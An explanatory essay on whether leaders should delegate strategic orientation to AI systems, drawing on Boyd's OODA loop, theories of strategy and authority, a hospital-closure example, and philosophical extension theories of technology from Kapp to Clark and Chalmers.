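# Delegating Strategic Orientation to AI Systems, and the View That Technology Extends Human Faculties

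## What strategic orientation is and what it means to delegate it

Strategic orientation is the work of interpreting a situation, deciding what matters in it and choosing the direction that later decisions follow. A chief executive does it when she concludes that a new competitor threatens the whole business and moves money and people accordingly. Generals and ministers do it too, usually with a staff who gather the facts and argue over what they mean. AI systems can now do much of that staff's work, including summarising reports, making forecasts, drafting options and recommending one. People disagree about whether leaders should also let these systems choose the direction. One line of argument starts from the extension view, an old idea that tools add to human faculties or help to carry out human intentions. Others start from what machines can and cannot do, or from what leaders owe to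 the people they lead.

The idea of orientation comes from military theory, and economics offers a workable test of whether a choice is strategic.

### Orientation in Boyd's loop

The best-known account of orientation is in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), a set of slide briefings from the 1980s by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. Air University Press published them two decades after his death. Boyd described conflict as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which he called the "OODA loop". In a dogfight, for example, a pilot sees the other aircraft, makes sense of what it is doing, chooses a manoeuvre and flies it, then observes the result and begins the cycle again.

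Boyd called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop" because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Popular versions of the loop instead treat observing, orienting, deciding and acting as equal steps and stress speed. Orientation includes people's inheritance, culture and previous experience. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, notes that the fuller version of the loop also includes new information and its analysis and synthesis. Two commanders with the same reports can therefore see different situations before either decides anything.

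To show what synthesis means, Boyd asked his audience to picture a skier, a motorboat, a bicycle and a toy tank, then keep only the skis, the outboard motor, the handlebars and the rubber treads. Together, these parts make a snowmobile. Reading a situation likewise includes building a picture that no one has supplied, so a leader who receives a finished list of options has let someone else do much of the orienting.

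He also thought that commanders and subordinates need a similar, mostly unspoken orientation so that they can act together without waiting for detailed orders. He cited the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish, who spent most of the 1967 war visiting his units because he saw no substitute for looking a subordinate in the eye. On this view, orientation in an organisation is partly shared and develops through contact between people, which makes it harder to delegate than a calculation.

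The OODA loop comes from air combat, and Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, doubts that it scales to the strategic level. He grants that it suits a single pilot with few inputs, but many people running loops at different paces form a system of dependent parts with more places to fail. Greenwood and Hoffman, retired Marine officers who admire Boyd, also think the loop needs adapting for strategy. In *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, they argue that strategy moves more slowly than a dogfight and that the groups who make it spend most of their effort finding the right problem. They replace "orient" with "design", which begins with framing the problem, and "act" with "disseminate and monitor", because a high headquarters mostly directs others.

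Johnson reports harsher critics, who see little use for the loop in nuclear brinkmanship, civil wars or insurgencies and object that nobody could falsify it. Defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how commanders think, not a tested model. But an analogy is not evidence that faster orientation wins wars, or that a machine can or cannot orient. Greenwood and Hoffman's revision keeps the narrower claim that people interpret a situation before they choose and that their interpretation guides the choice, which does not depend on air combat.

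### Which choices are strategic

Boyd gives no rule for telling a leader's strategic decisions from the rest. Eric Van den Steen derives one from what a strategy does for an organisation. His Harvard Business School working paper, *A Formal Theory of Strategy* (2013), defines strategy as "the smallest set of (core) choices to optimally guide the other choices". The published version is worded slightly more strongly, saying that the strategic choices may guide the others or force them.

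The definition is based on a game in which several people each make a choice that affects a common project, knowing little about what the others will do. Without a strategist, they make decisions that are sensible individually but don't fit together, which is what people usually mean when they complain that an organisation has no strategy. One person, the strategist, can use resources to investigate some of the choices and announce a few of them to everyone. In equilibrium she announces exactly the set in the definition, which can be tiny. In Van den Steen's example of 1,000 choices that all interact equally, the strategist investigates six or seven at most, even when investigating uses no resources. If everyone shares one objective, announcing a single choice is enough.

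Some of the results conflict with how people usually use the word "strategic". "Maximise shareholder value" is a poor strategic choice because nobody was in doubt about it, so it gives no guidance. A decision about what not to do can be very strategic, since it often conveys a lot. Irreversibility makes a strategy more valuable and makes the decisions that interact with the irreversible one more strategic, but it does not by itself make a decision more strategic.

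A strategy in this sense is also the smallest set of decisions that someone must settle centrally for the organisation to act consistently. A leader could therefore give away most of the organisation's direction by delegating only those few decisions, even while still making hundreds of others.

In the game, the strategist looks for the choices that serve the project best, but the set-up already fixes what counts as serving it well. Real leaders often have to decide that too.

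### A hospital group decides what it is for

Suppose a non-profit hospital group runs a large city hospital and a dozen small rural clinics around it. The clinics lose money and struggle to hire doctors. The city hospital has a strong reputation for cancer care and heart surgery, and a long waiting list. The board must decide whether the group should close the clinics and become a specialist network.

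This choice is strategic by Van den Steen's test because it guides other decisions. Once the group has decided to stop offering general care in the countryside, the people who hire, build, buy equipment and run ambulances know what to do next. A goal like "provide excellent care" would not change what any department does. The choice is also hard to undo once the doctors have left and the group has sold the buildings, which makes related decisions, such as those about patient transport, more strategic too.

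The board's choice involves both prediction and judgement. Prediction is estimating what is or will be the case, including what would follow from an action. Judgement is deciding which questions to ask, how much each outcome matters and what to commit to. In the 2026 article *AI as strategist*, the University of Toronto economist Gans makes much the same distinction, arguing that as prediction becomes easier to obtain, the scarce resource is the ability to define goals and weigh trade-offs.

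| Question before the board | Kind of question |
|---|---|
| How many rural patients would travel to the city, and how many would go without care? | Forecast |
| How many more operations could the city hospital perform with the clinics' money and staff? | Forecast |
| Could the group fill the clinics' vacancies over the next ten years? | Forecast |
| Does "access to care" mean distance, waiting time or the number of people who get treatment? | Judgement, though it looks technical |
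| How should the board weigh lives saved in the city against lives lost in the villages? | Judgement |
| Does the group owe anything to towns that have relied on it for decades? | Judgement; the answer settles what the group is for |

A board cannot answer the last three questions by forecasting alone. Suppose a system correctly predicted that closing the clinics would save forty lives a year in the city and lead to fifteen more deaths a year in the countryside. A board that counts all lives alike would have a strong reason to close them, but one that regards the group as the countryside's provider of last resort could accept both figures and keep the clinics open.

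The forecasts themselves also depend on judgement. Someone chose to predict deaths but not, for example, births far from a midwife, and framed the decision as closing or keeping the clinics, when the group could also transfer them to the county or run mobile ones. These choices are orientation in Boyd's sense, and they come before any forecast. Johnson, who argues against automating command, expects the line between machine prediction and human judgement to blur in practice.

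Once judgement has picked a course, commitment binds the organisation to it so that others can rely on the choice. The board may judge that closure is right and still fail to commit credibly if the surgeons it hopes to recruit suspect that it will back down after the first protest. Gans, building on Van den Steen, stresses that people follow an announced strategy only if they believe it will hold. A leader who controls the key decisions can make them believe this, but an outside consultant usually cannot. Formal control matters less where people already trust the strategist's choices. Gans gives the example of the android officer Data in *Star Trek*, who takes command of a ship, makes sound decisions without explaining them and nearly provokes a mutiny. An AI system could forecast well, and even weigh the outcomes as the board would, without being able to commit the group to anything.

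### Advice, delegation and where authority ends up

A board that asks an AI system for forecasts, or even a full recommendation, still makes the decision itself. It delegates the decision when the system's output is final. Gans urges leaders to use this distinction to sort their decisions into those AI should make and those it should only inform. In one of his examples, a hospital lets AI schedule the operating rooms but leaves staffing decisions to human administrators.

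When people delegate scheduling, they set the purpose and the limits, and the system decides within them. White (2026), of the US Army War College, describes a military form of this delegation. Automated air defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome predict where an incoming threat will be and fire at it without a further human decision. The commander sets the conditions under which the system may act in advance, including how confident its prediction must be. According to Greenwood and Hoffman, the commander is responsible for both the decision and the freedom of action he or she delegates.

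To delegate the choice of direction, the hospital board would have to let the system answer the last question in the table and commit to following its answer. In the operating-room case, the limits come from a purpose that people have already chosen. Here the system would choose the purpose, so its only limits would be the law and whatever power the board keeps to take the authority back.

Organisations divided up decisions in such ways long before AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the example of company directors, who have wide powers while shareholders keep the formal say over a few matters, such as mergers and the election of directors. The paper is mainly about a less visible transfer, in which one party keeps formal authority (the right to decide) while real authority (effective control over the decision) moves to another.

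In their model a principal (here, the board) has formal authority and can always overrule an agent (here, the AI system). Both try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal has found out, she picks her favourite project. If she has not and the agent has, her best move is to approve the agent's proposal, because a blind pick of her own could turn out much worse. Her expected payoff is

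*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*),

where *B* is the profit from her favourite project, *α* is the fraction of that profit she can expect from the agent's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to find out for herself. The agent's choice goes through with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*. Put in some illustrative numbers. If a busy board forms its own view on one proposal in ten, and the system has an answer 95 per cent of the time, the system's choice prevails in about 86 per cent of cases. The board signs every one of them and has given up no right at all.

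This can happen even to a sensible board. When *α* is close to 1, the board loses little by approving proposals, but when *α* is low, it endorses many projects worse than those it would have picked with better information. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority downwards, and a board short of time is the kind that would buy such a system.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a major reason to give up formal authority is that an agent works harder to gather information when nobody can overrule it. Unlike a human subordinate, software has no obvious need for that incentive. A board can get the system's information without giving up formal authority, so authority over strategy seems more likely to shift to AI systems gradually than through a formal decision.

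Formal transfers do happen, however. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that an AI system named SKAI had joined its board of directors with voting rights. The system analyses regulatory documents and the board's decisions since 2008. Marabai (2025) reports in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that it votes on strategic, financial and governance decisions. A notice from the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, records the first session in which it took part. A vote is a share of formal authority, but it may bring little real authority when it is one among several. An AI system may have a great deal of real authority even without a vote if the directors have read only its summary.

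People disagree about how much of its strategic orientation a board like the hospital group's should delegate to AI. Those who see AI as an extension of the leader expect it to help her perceive and do more while she still sets the direction. Others hold that machines lack judgement, however well they predict, and so cannot decide what the group is for. Some argue separately that people should keep authority whatever machines can do, because the people affected by a decision need someone who can answer for it. Advocates of earned delegation, including Gans for some kinds of decision, would let a system decide more as its record justifies it.

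## The view that technology extends human faculties

People who expect AI to extend a leader's abilities are using an idea much older than computers. Lawson (2017), in *Technology and the Extension of Human Capabilities*, traces it back to Aristotle. He defines an extension theory as any theory that says technological artefacts extend the human organism by replicating, amplifying or supplementing its bodily or mental faculties or capabilities. An artefact is any object people have made, from a knife to a telephone network.

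Theories that fit this definition differ on what technology extends. A hammer could extend the carpenter's arm, her power to strike, her intention to join two boards, or her means of joining them. The choice matters little for a hammer but more for a machine that plans or recommends. If the machine extends one of a leader's faculties, it does more of something she already does. If it extends her intention, it carries out what she wants. If it extends her means, it is another tool she can use, whether or not it works like anything in her mind.

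### Kapp: tools as projected organs

The German philosopher Ernst Kapp gave the first detailed version of this view in 1877, in a book now translated as *Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (2018). Brey (2000) explains in *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties* that Kapp thought people unconsciously transfer the form, function and usual proportions of their bodies to the things they make. He called this "projection". A bent finger becomes a hook, the hollow of the hand becomes a bowl, and the arm and hand become a rake, an oar or a shovel.

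Kapp argued that a toolmaker wants to increase the power of some organ, so the tool can take its proper shape only from that organ. Things that do the same job must therefore look alike, though the maker need not notice the likeness and people often see it only afterwards. Kapp found it in large systems too, comparing railways to blood vessels and telegraph cables to nerves. He thought people could drop the words "so to speak" when making the telegraph comparison, and he also described nerves as the cable installations of the animal body.

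That reversal is part of Kapp's interest in technology as a way of gaining knowledge. In *Der Weltgeist in Texas*, Scholz thinks most readers miss this interest because they read Kapp through later theories that treat technology as a kind of prosthesis. In the opening passage of *Selections from Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (2018), Kapp leads up to projection with a remark by the socialist Ferdinand Lassalle, who called "absolute self-production" the most profound point in humankind.

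Kapp was less clear about what happens to the organ when a tool extends it. He called tools continuations of organs and wrote that many of them enhance the natural power of the hand and arm. But according to Brey, he tended to see artefacts more as replacements for organs than as supplements to them. Kapp's theory, the oldest detailed extension theory, therefore does not establish that people keep using a faculty once a machine extends it.

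The theory is also hard to test. A long list of resemblances shows that some tools look like organs, but not that their makers based them on organs. If projection is unconscious, the makers' own accounts cannot count against it. Testing is harder still when the resemblance is looser. In a passage reprinted in 2013, Kapp described language as the image of a whole set of organic functions working together, whereas other projections copy a single group of organs. He also treated the state as an outward form of human nature, though it resembles no particular organ.

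Kapp concluded that technology serves individuals and communities only when it is a projection of human faculties, and that technology developed merely to fit a larger technological system ends up limiting people's freedom, security and culture.

### McLuhan: amplification and numbness

The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan kept the claim about function but not the one about shape. In *Understanding Media* (1964), he treats every technology as an extension that amplifies or speeds up something people already do. The wheel extends "the feet in rotation", clothing extends the skin, and the telephone extends the ear. Electric media extend the central nervous system, because they store and move information as nerves and brains do. He expected a final phase, the "technological simulation of consciousness", in which a whole society would share the creative process of knowing.

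McLuhan thought that each extension of a human faculty numbs the person who uses it. He took the idea from the Greek myth of Narcissus. In his reading, Narcissus mistook his reflection for another person rather than falling in love with himself, and the reflection numbed him until he became its "servomechanism", a device that keeps adjusting itself to follow a signal. McLuhan thought that people who constantly use any technology end up in the same position. One of his examples is "the executive of his clock", who buys a clock to organise his work and ends up fitting his work to it.

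McLuhan explained the numbness with an idea from Hans Selye and Adolphe Jonas, medical researchers who held that the body protects itself from an irritation it cannot avoid by cutting off the affected part. His example was the wheel. As trade grew, people had heavier loads to carry, and under that pressure they moved the work of the feet outside the body. The wheel then amplified this one function so much that the nervous system could bear it only by blocking perception. McLuhan called the process "self-amputation". On this account, numbness comes with the amplification itself, so careful use would not prevent it.

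There is little evidence for this part of the theory. McLuhan admits that Selye and Jonas did not set out to explain inventions. He supports applying their ideas to technology with comparisons, such as one to a headset that dental patients used to drown out the pain of the drill with noise. The comparison does not show that a person who relies on a tool perceives less or becomes worse at the task. Showing that would require measuring what people can do before and after they adopt the tool.

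McLuhan made a stronger case when he described how a new medium changes the scale and pace of what people do. The railway expanded existing movement so much that new kinds of cities grew up, regardless of what the trains carried. He mocked the broadcasting executive David Sarnoff for assuming that a technology could only add to what people already are.

His example from the Pentagon is close to strategic work. Jet travel let specialists fly to distant places and report back. Every few minutes a gong called staff away from their desks to hear one of these reports, while their paperwork piled up. The specialists often arrived unable to spell the name of the place where they were to be the experts. This is an anecdote, but in Boyd's terms it describes an organisation that was observing more and orienting less.

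He also asked, "Who owns your extended eyes?" and warned that people who lease out their senses and nerves to private interests have few rights left. The hospital board from the earlier example would be in that position if it relied solely on a vendor's forecasting system for information about its rural patients.

### Rothenberg: intentions, and what technology leaves out

The American philosopher David Rothenberg argues in *Hand's End* (1993) that technology mainly extends human intentions, and human faculties only secondarily. People make things because they want something, and then use those things to pursue it. Rothenberg does not spell out why tools that extend intentions also extend faculties, but Brey suggests that people carried out their intentions with their arms and eyes before they had tools, so the tools that took over tend to have some of the same functions.

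Rothenberg sorted technologies into those that extend action and those that extend thought. Hand tools, vehicles and fixed structures such as roads and irrigation ditches extend action. The technologies of thought include telescopes, which extend perception, and photographs and recordings, which extend memory. They also include what he called "tools of abstraction", among which he counted computers and calculators as well as natural languages and number systems.

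In his account, artefacts and intentions influence each other. A good hand tool is nearly "transparent", meaning that it lets the user do what she intended. Roads and buildings are less transparent because they impose an order of their own. Artefacts of this kind also change people's intentions and produce new ones. As people gain new means, their priorities shift, they notice new gaps in what they have, and they build more things to fill them. For instance, a hospital board that acquires accurate forecasts of waiting times may start to care more about waiting times.

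Rothenberg thought that techniques can extend only those human aspects "for which we possess a mechanical understanding", as Brey quotes him. People know roughly how an eye or a hand works, so they can attach a device to it. Rothenberg did not think that people have this kind of understanding of judgement, morality or "the sense of place". By judgement he meant a basic human faculty, which is broader than the judgement that economists contrast with prediction.

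He excluded judgement because nobody understands it mechanically and so nobody knows how to build it, which is different from holding that it would be wrong to delegate it. The exclusion also protects judgement less than it first seems to. If artefacts change what people want, they can alter the aims that someone brings to a decision without extending her judgement.

### Brey: extending the means

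Brey wanted a sense of "extension" narrow enough to be informative, under which the claim that technology extends human faculties would be literally true and free of counterexamples. He rejected Kapp's theory because fishing nets, books, lighters and telephones don't resemble any human organ. Comparing a net to webbed fingers doesn't support the theory, because anything resembles anything else in some respect.

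McLuhan's theory can account for the fishing net, since it requires only that a technology share a function with a human faculty. It cannot account for the electric light, because no human faculty produces even a modest amount of light. Explosives, electromagnets and roads also do things that have no interesting counterpart in the body. A defender could reply that hands and ionisers both "transform matter", but this description is so general that it leaves the claim nearly empty.

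McLuhan was fascinated by the electric light. He argued that it changed when and where people could do things, whether they used it for brain surgery or for baseball at night. Brey's objection counts against the further claim that every technology enhances something the body already does, but not against McLuhan's argument about the consequences of light.

Brey's view is closest to Rothenberg's, but he finds Rothenberg ambiguous. Rothenberg sometimes wrote as though every artefact corresponds to an organ, but the electric light corresponds to none. More often he wrote that technology extends intentions, and Brey has trouble seeing how an object could extend an intention. Brey also points out that this would be a theory about extending the will, when it was supposed to be about faculties.

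People constantly try to change the world to fit their intentions, and at first they have only their bodily and mental faculties to do it with. Brey's own extension thesis is that all artefacts "extend the set of naturally given means" by which people realise their intentions, while the intentions themselves are not extended. Suppose someone wants an apple that hangs ten feet above her head on a tree she cannot climb. She can get it with a ladder or a long stick. An artefact does not have to resemble a human faculty to extend a person's means, so the thesis covers lamps as well as ladders.

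Brey counts the mind's consciously controlled faculties as means, along with the limbs and senses. He treats the will separately, as the faculty that forms intentions and decides on courses of action. Mental arithmetic and a pocket calculator are therefore both instruments of the will. The hospital board's forecasts fit this view because the board can use them to pursue an aim it already has. The thesis starts from an intention that someone has already formed, so the question of what the group is for comes before it.

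The repair avoids the counterexamples by being very broad. Brey accepts that a stone picked up in the woods can extend a person, as can a trained animal or another human being. In his example, a landlord hires an expert to calculate how much rice to plant and labourers to plant it. The expert extends the landlord's mental abilities, and the labourers extend his physical ones. Brey's largest example comes from the historian Lewis Mumford, who described ancient monarchies as "megamachines" made of people. In this sense, a chief of staff extends a general just as a planning program would, so anyone who thinks a leader may delegate to one but not the other needs a further reason.

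Brey points out that one artefact can serve several people's intentions at once. A seat belt protects the driver from injury and the insurer from financial loss, and a commercial AI system would likewise serve both the board that uses it and the company that sells it. Brey also doubts that an artefact can extend an organisation, because an organisation has no body. A system that the hospital group buys would add to the group's means but could extend only the faculties of the people who work there.

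### Replacing, supplementing and enhancing a faculty

Many artefacts share a function with a human faculty, and Brey calls these "amplificatory" extensions. He uses "complementary" for the many others that have new functions, such as magnets. An amplificatory artefact can relate to the faculty in three ways, which also describe different uses of a forecasting system.

| Relation | Brey's example | The same relation in the hospital case |
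|---|---|---|
| Replacement: the artefact makes the faculty redundant for the task | Driving a car, in which the legs no longer provide the transport | Planners pass on the system's forecast and stop making their own |
| Supplementation: the artefact and the faculty both perform the function | Clothing, which adds to the skin's own control of heat | Planners make their own forecast and set the system's beside it |
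| Enhancement: the artefact and the faculty work as one unit | A telescope, which works only together with an eye | Planners test their own assumptions by changing them in the system and watching what follows |

All three count as extension in Brey's sense, so AI can extend a leader whether or not she still does any of the work herself. The hospital could use the same software in any of the three ways. An artefact also does not have to do the job better than a person to count as an extension. Brey notes that people build many devices just to avoid tasks they can already perform well.

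A device can also work closely with a person without amplifying anything. Hands cannot saw wood unaided, so a saw does not amplify them, but hand and saw still form a working unit. Brey applies this idea to mental work. A person and a calculator do a calculation together as a system, and the person's part includes knowing which operations to perform and in what order. Supporters of the extended mind go further, holding that an outside object used in the right way can be part of a person's thinking.

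### Where the theories still disagree

In *Taking Stock of Extension Theory of Technology*, Steinert (2016) identifies four influential views of what technology extends: the human organism; the lived body and the senses; intentions and desires; and faculties and capabilities. Kapp's theory fits the first view and Rothenberg's the third. Steinert draws on Brey for the advantages of the fourth.

The lived body is the body as a person experiences it from the inside. The usual example of an artefact extending it is a blind man's cane. Once he has learned to use the cane, he stops noticing it and perceives the pavement through it. Brey follows the philosopher Don Ihde in calling this an "embodiment relation". An artefact can also extend someone's means without being experienced this way, as a roof does.

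Steinert adds that a designer's purpose does not determine what an object extends, since a person could feel her way along a wall with a book much as a blind man does with his cane. Likewise, a vendor may sell a program as decision support, but whether it supports or replaces a board's thinking depends on how the board uses it.

Lawson complained in 2008 that Brey had left unclear what extension means, but Steinert disagrees. In Lawson's own version, technology extends human capabilities. He distinguishes this from theories in which technology extends faculties more or less directly. A faculty is a power that a person has, such as memory, whereas a capability is something she is able to do. A hospital board with a good forecasting system is capable of forecasting even if no director has become any better at it.

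Lawson also uses the idea for a different purpose. Brey treats every artefact as an extension, whereas Lawson uses the extension of capabilities to help distinguish technological artefacts from other artefacts, so some artefacts must fall outside it. They might disagree about a wedding ring, which Brey would include because people use it to show that they are married. Lawson's narrower version is more informative about the artefacts it covers, but unlike Brey, he has to defend a boundary between technological artefacts and others.

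### Licklider: a partnership that might not last

While philosophers debated the definition, two American researchers turned the idea into programmes for building computers. One of them, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, thought "extension" was the wrong word for what he wanted. His *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) applies the phrase "mechanically extended man" to older machines, whose operators supplied the initiative, the direction and the criterion of success. By 1960, the operators of some large computer systems mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate, and Licklider suggested that these systems were "humanly extended machines". He hoped for something in between, with people and computers depending on each other as a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it do.

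Licklider's evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. In one case he spent several hours putting the data from six experiments into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that a sample of one person was inadequate.

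Licklider derived a division of labour from this. People would set the goals, ask the questions, form the hypotheses, define the criteria and judge the results. Computers would do the routine work that prepares the way for a decision, such as running simulations and testing models against data. This is close to the modern division between judgement and prediction, but Licklider let the two overlap somewhat. He expected computers to make elementary evaluations of proposed courses of action where the statistics allowed it, and to help recognise what is relevant, though with "a clearly secondary status". He also thought the human and computer contributions would often be hard to separate, for example when a computer suggested a course of action that the person already favoured.

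In his time study, Licklider also found that his choice of what to attempt depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on how much clerical work it would take. If so, a machine that removes the clerical work also changes which questions people ask, even if nobody consults it about them.

Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he allowed that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. His division of labour rested on a forecast of what people and machines would each do well, and he offered no principle on which people should keep setting the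 goals once machines could do so.

Licklider also considered which leaders would want such a partnership. He thought business usually moved slowly enough for briefings and conferences, so a company president could leave the machine to computer specialists and would take it up only as a hobby. A military commander, who might have ten minutes for a critical decision, would need to work with the computer directly. Urgency brought the leader and the machine together, and in Aghion and Tirole's account the same pressure shifts real authority.

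### Engelbart: augmenting the whole system

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, stayed closer to the extension view and came close to Brey's version of it four decades earlier. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force, describes his proposed tools as extensions of the means people had already developed to apply their native abilities. He wanted to make people better able to approach a complex situation, understand it as far as they need to, and solve its problems. He named diplomats and executives among those he hoped to help, and he included problems that last twenty years.

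Engelbart divided the means of extending human abilities into artefacts, language, methods and training. Someone with ordinary inborn abilities but no training cannot drive a car through traffic, so a new machine is only one part of an improvement. He therefore treated the trained person and her tools, concepts and methods as a single unit.

Engelbart wrote a short piece of fiction about an architect who works at a screen with a computer he calls his "clerk". The architect has already thought up several layouts for a building on a steep hillside. As he enters changes, the computer redraws the site and fetches information from handbooks. When he wonders whether glare from the windows could blind drivers on the road above, the computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto it between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart presents the scene as an illustration of where the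 work might lead, so it is not evidence that this division of work, in which the person raises the question and the computer calculates the answer, would hold in practice.

Engelbart's analysis of how people do complex work is more general. Every task consists of smaller ones. To write an important memo, someone has to plan it, develop the content, compose the text, and produce and distribute copies. She also needs what Engelbart calls an "executive capability" to use her other capabilities in the right order and at the right time. He traces it to a mixture of habit, strategy, rules of thumb, prejudice, learned method and intuition. A programmer could write down some of these, such as the rules of thumb, more easily than others.

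Engelbart expected that changing how people do a small task would also change how they do larger ones. If a writing machine let people copy and rearrange text quickly, they could start with a jumble of thoughts and reorder it as they went. They could then keep track of more complicated lines of thought and take on more complicated procedures. Rothenberg later worried about how new means give people new intentions, but Engelbart saw the spread of changes mainly as an opportunity and wanted researchers to speed it up.

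Engelbart does not claim that better tools, language and methods would raise a person's native intelligence. The amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system that they form with the person. An architect with a good clerk could therefore design better buildings without becoming a better architect. Engelbart writes that the system's work of understanding and solving problems is "subject to human motivation, purpose, and will". He presents this as a description of the system, not as a rule for the people who would build it.

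## Does the extension view show that judgement should stay human?

Someone who wants leaders to keep strategic judgement could argue from the extension view in five steps:

1. Technology extends human faculties, or the means by which people carry out their intentions.
2. Whatever technology extends stays under the direction of the person it extends.
3. AI is a technology.
4. So a strategy that a leader makes with AI support is still a human strategy.
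5. So AI should not replace human judgement.

Kapp, McLuhan, Rothenberg and Brey each defend a version of the first step, but none argues for the last step in this way. The five steps reconstruct what people often seem to mean when they call AI just a tool.

### Where the description turns into a rule

The first step is easiest to defend in Brey's version, but in that version a machine can extend a leader by taking over her thinking. Rothenberg's version excludes judgement from the faculties that technology can extend, but this exclusion would fail if engineers built a machine that judged well.

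The third step is hard to dispute, since people design AI systems to serve their ends. But it adds little support to the argument, because Brey's extensions need not be technologies.

The argument's main problem is its second step, because "stays under the direction" could mean either that people do direct whatever extends them or that they ought to. If it means that they do, the argument can reach step four at most, because the conclusion contains a "should" and none of the premises do. If it means that they ought to, the step assumes much of what the argument is meant to prove.

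The descriptive reading would also make a rule against replacing leaders' judgement with AI unnecessary. If people always directed the technology they used, AI could never replace that judgement. Anyone who thinks leaders need the rule must accept that people don't always direct their technology. McLuhan accepted this when he described the executive who ends up serving his clock.

The fourth step is also ambiguous. A strategy may count as human because a person asked for it, or because a person's judgement determined its content. Nearly every AI-written strategy is human in the first sense, but people who worry about delegation care about the second.

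### Four cases: who directs what

A calculator fits the second step well. The user decides which sum is worth doing and which operations to perform. She cannot see how the calculator gets the answer, but she can check it by hand, and the calculator does not affect what she wants to know.

When a pilot uses an autopilot, she chooses the course and height, and the system makes the adjustments. She can switch it off, so her control of the aircraft depends on noticing when she should. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites aviation research in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their awareness of the situation and their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. The weakened skills are the ones a pilot needs to know when to take over. She can therefore lose some of her ability to direct the aircraft even though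 she keeps the authority to do so.

A chief of staff who acts in the leader's name has her own opinions and ambitions. In Brey's examples of people and animals as extensions, an owner has to train an animal to obey with rewards and punishments, and a monarch needs a hierarchy that enforces his commands. The leader likewise has to direct her chief of staff through instructions, a shared view of the situation and the threat of dismissal. If the leader is too busy to do this, real authority passes to the chief of staff, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

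When a leader's chief of staff settles a matter that the leader has never considered, the decision is human only because the chief of staff is human, since the leader's judgement plays no part in it. An AI system in the same post would extend the leader's means just as much, so the extension view provides no basis for distinguishing the two arrangements.

Suppose the head of the hospital group types "Write a five-year strategy for us" into an AI system and adopts the result. She wanted a strategy and the system was a means of getting one, so it extended her in Brey's sense. But her request didn't specify whether to close the clinics, what "access to care" means or what the group owes the rural towns. By Van den Steen's definition, the system made the strategic choices and she only accepted them.

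A leader might not notice if an AI system set the direction for her. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that theories of tool use traditionally treat the person as the only source of purposeful steps. On that assumption, a tool feels effortless because it responds closely to its user. Their counterexample is a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements to improve her game. It feels like part of her arm, but it anticipates what she will do and intervenes in ways she is not fully aware of. They compare generative AI to clay that starts to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands. So when a leader reads a draft and feels that it expresses just what she had in mind, the feeling is not evidence that she set the direction.

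Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo do not think that outside suggestions always displace the person. Suppose a speaker cannot find the word to describe Gilles Deleuze's philosophical writing, and she adopts a colleague's suggestion, "abstruse". The word becomes hers because she already held the opinion. They also distinguish exchanges by how finely the contributions are mixed. Someone who shapes a text with an AI system phrase by phrase is creating it jointly, whereas two parties who swap complete pieces are closer to having a conversation. The one-line request is closer to a conversation. The head of the hospital group has received a proposal, and she can still make it her own by working out what it assumes and changing what she rejects. The second step would then be true of her because of what she did with the draft.

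### Otto's notebook

The argument so far assumes that the leader's mind and the tool are separate. In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) deny that this is always so. Their first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, whereas rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, instead of imagining the rotation. Clark and Chalmers conclude that if people would call a process part of thinking when it happens in the head, they should also call it that when it happens outside.

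Clark and Chalmers extend this from thinking to belief in their best-known example. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook where he writes down whatever he needs to remember. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and they argue that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook.

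A common reply is that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and came to believe the address itself when he read it. Clark and Chalmers answer that nobody describes Inga as first believing that her memory contains the address and then consulting it. Otto uses the notebook as automatically as she uses her memory, so the extra belief explains nothing. They also imagine a twin of Otto whose notebook wrongly gives 51st Street. The twin is physically the same as Otto from the skin inwards, but he walks to 51st Street, and they say he has a different belief. On this view, the error in the notebook is an error in the twin's belief, not just bad advice he received.

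They do not count every handy source of information as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook has four features that support its claim:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why he wrote it down.

Clark and Chalmers say it is debatable whether the fourth feature is required, because people may acquire some beliefs without consciously endorsing them. In 1998, they thought the Internet would probably lack several of the features for most users.

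### If judgement can be extended too

If an AI system can be part of a leader's mind, she may lose no more by letting it make a judgement than Otto does by looking up an address. A rule that judgement must stay human would then permit the delegation its supporters want to prevent.

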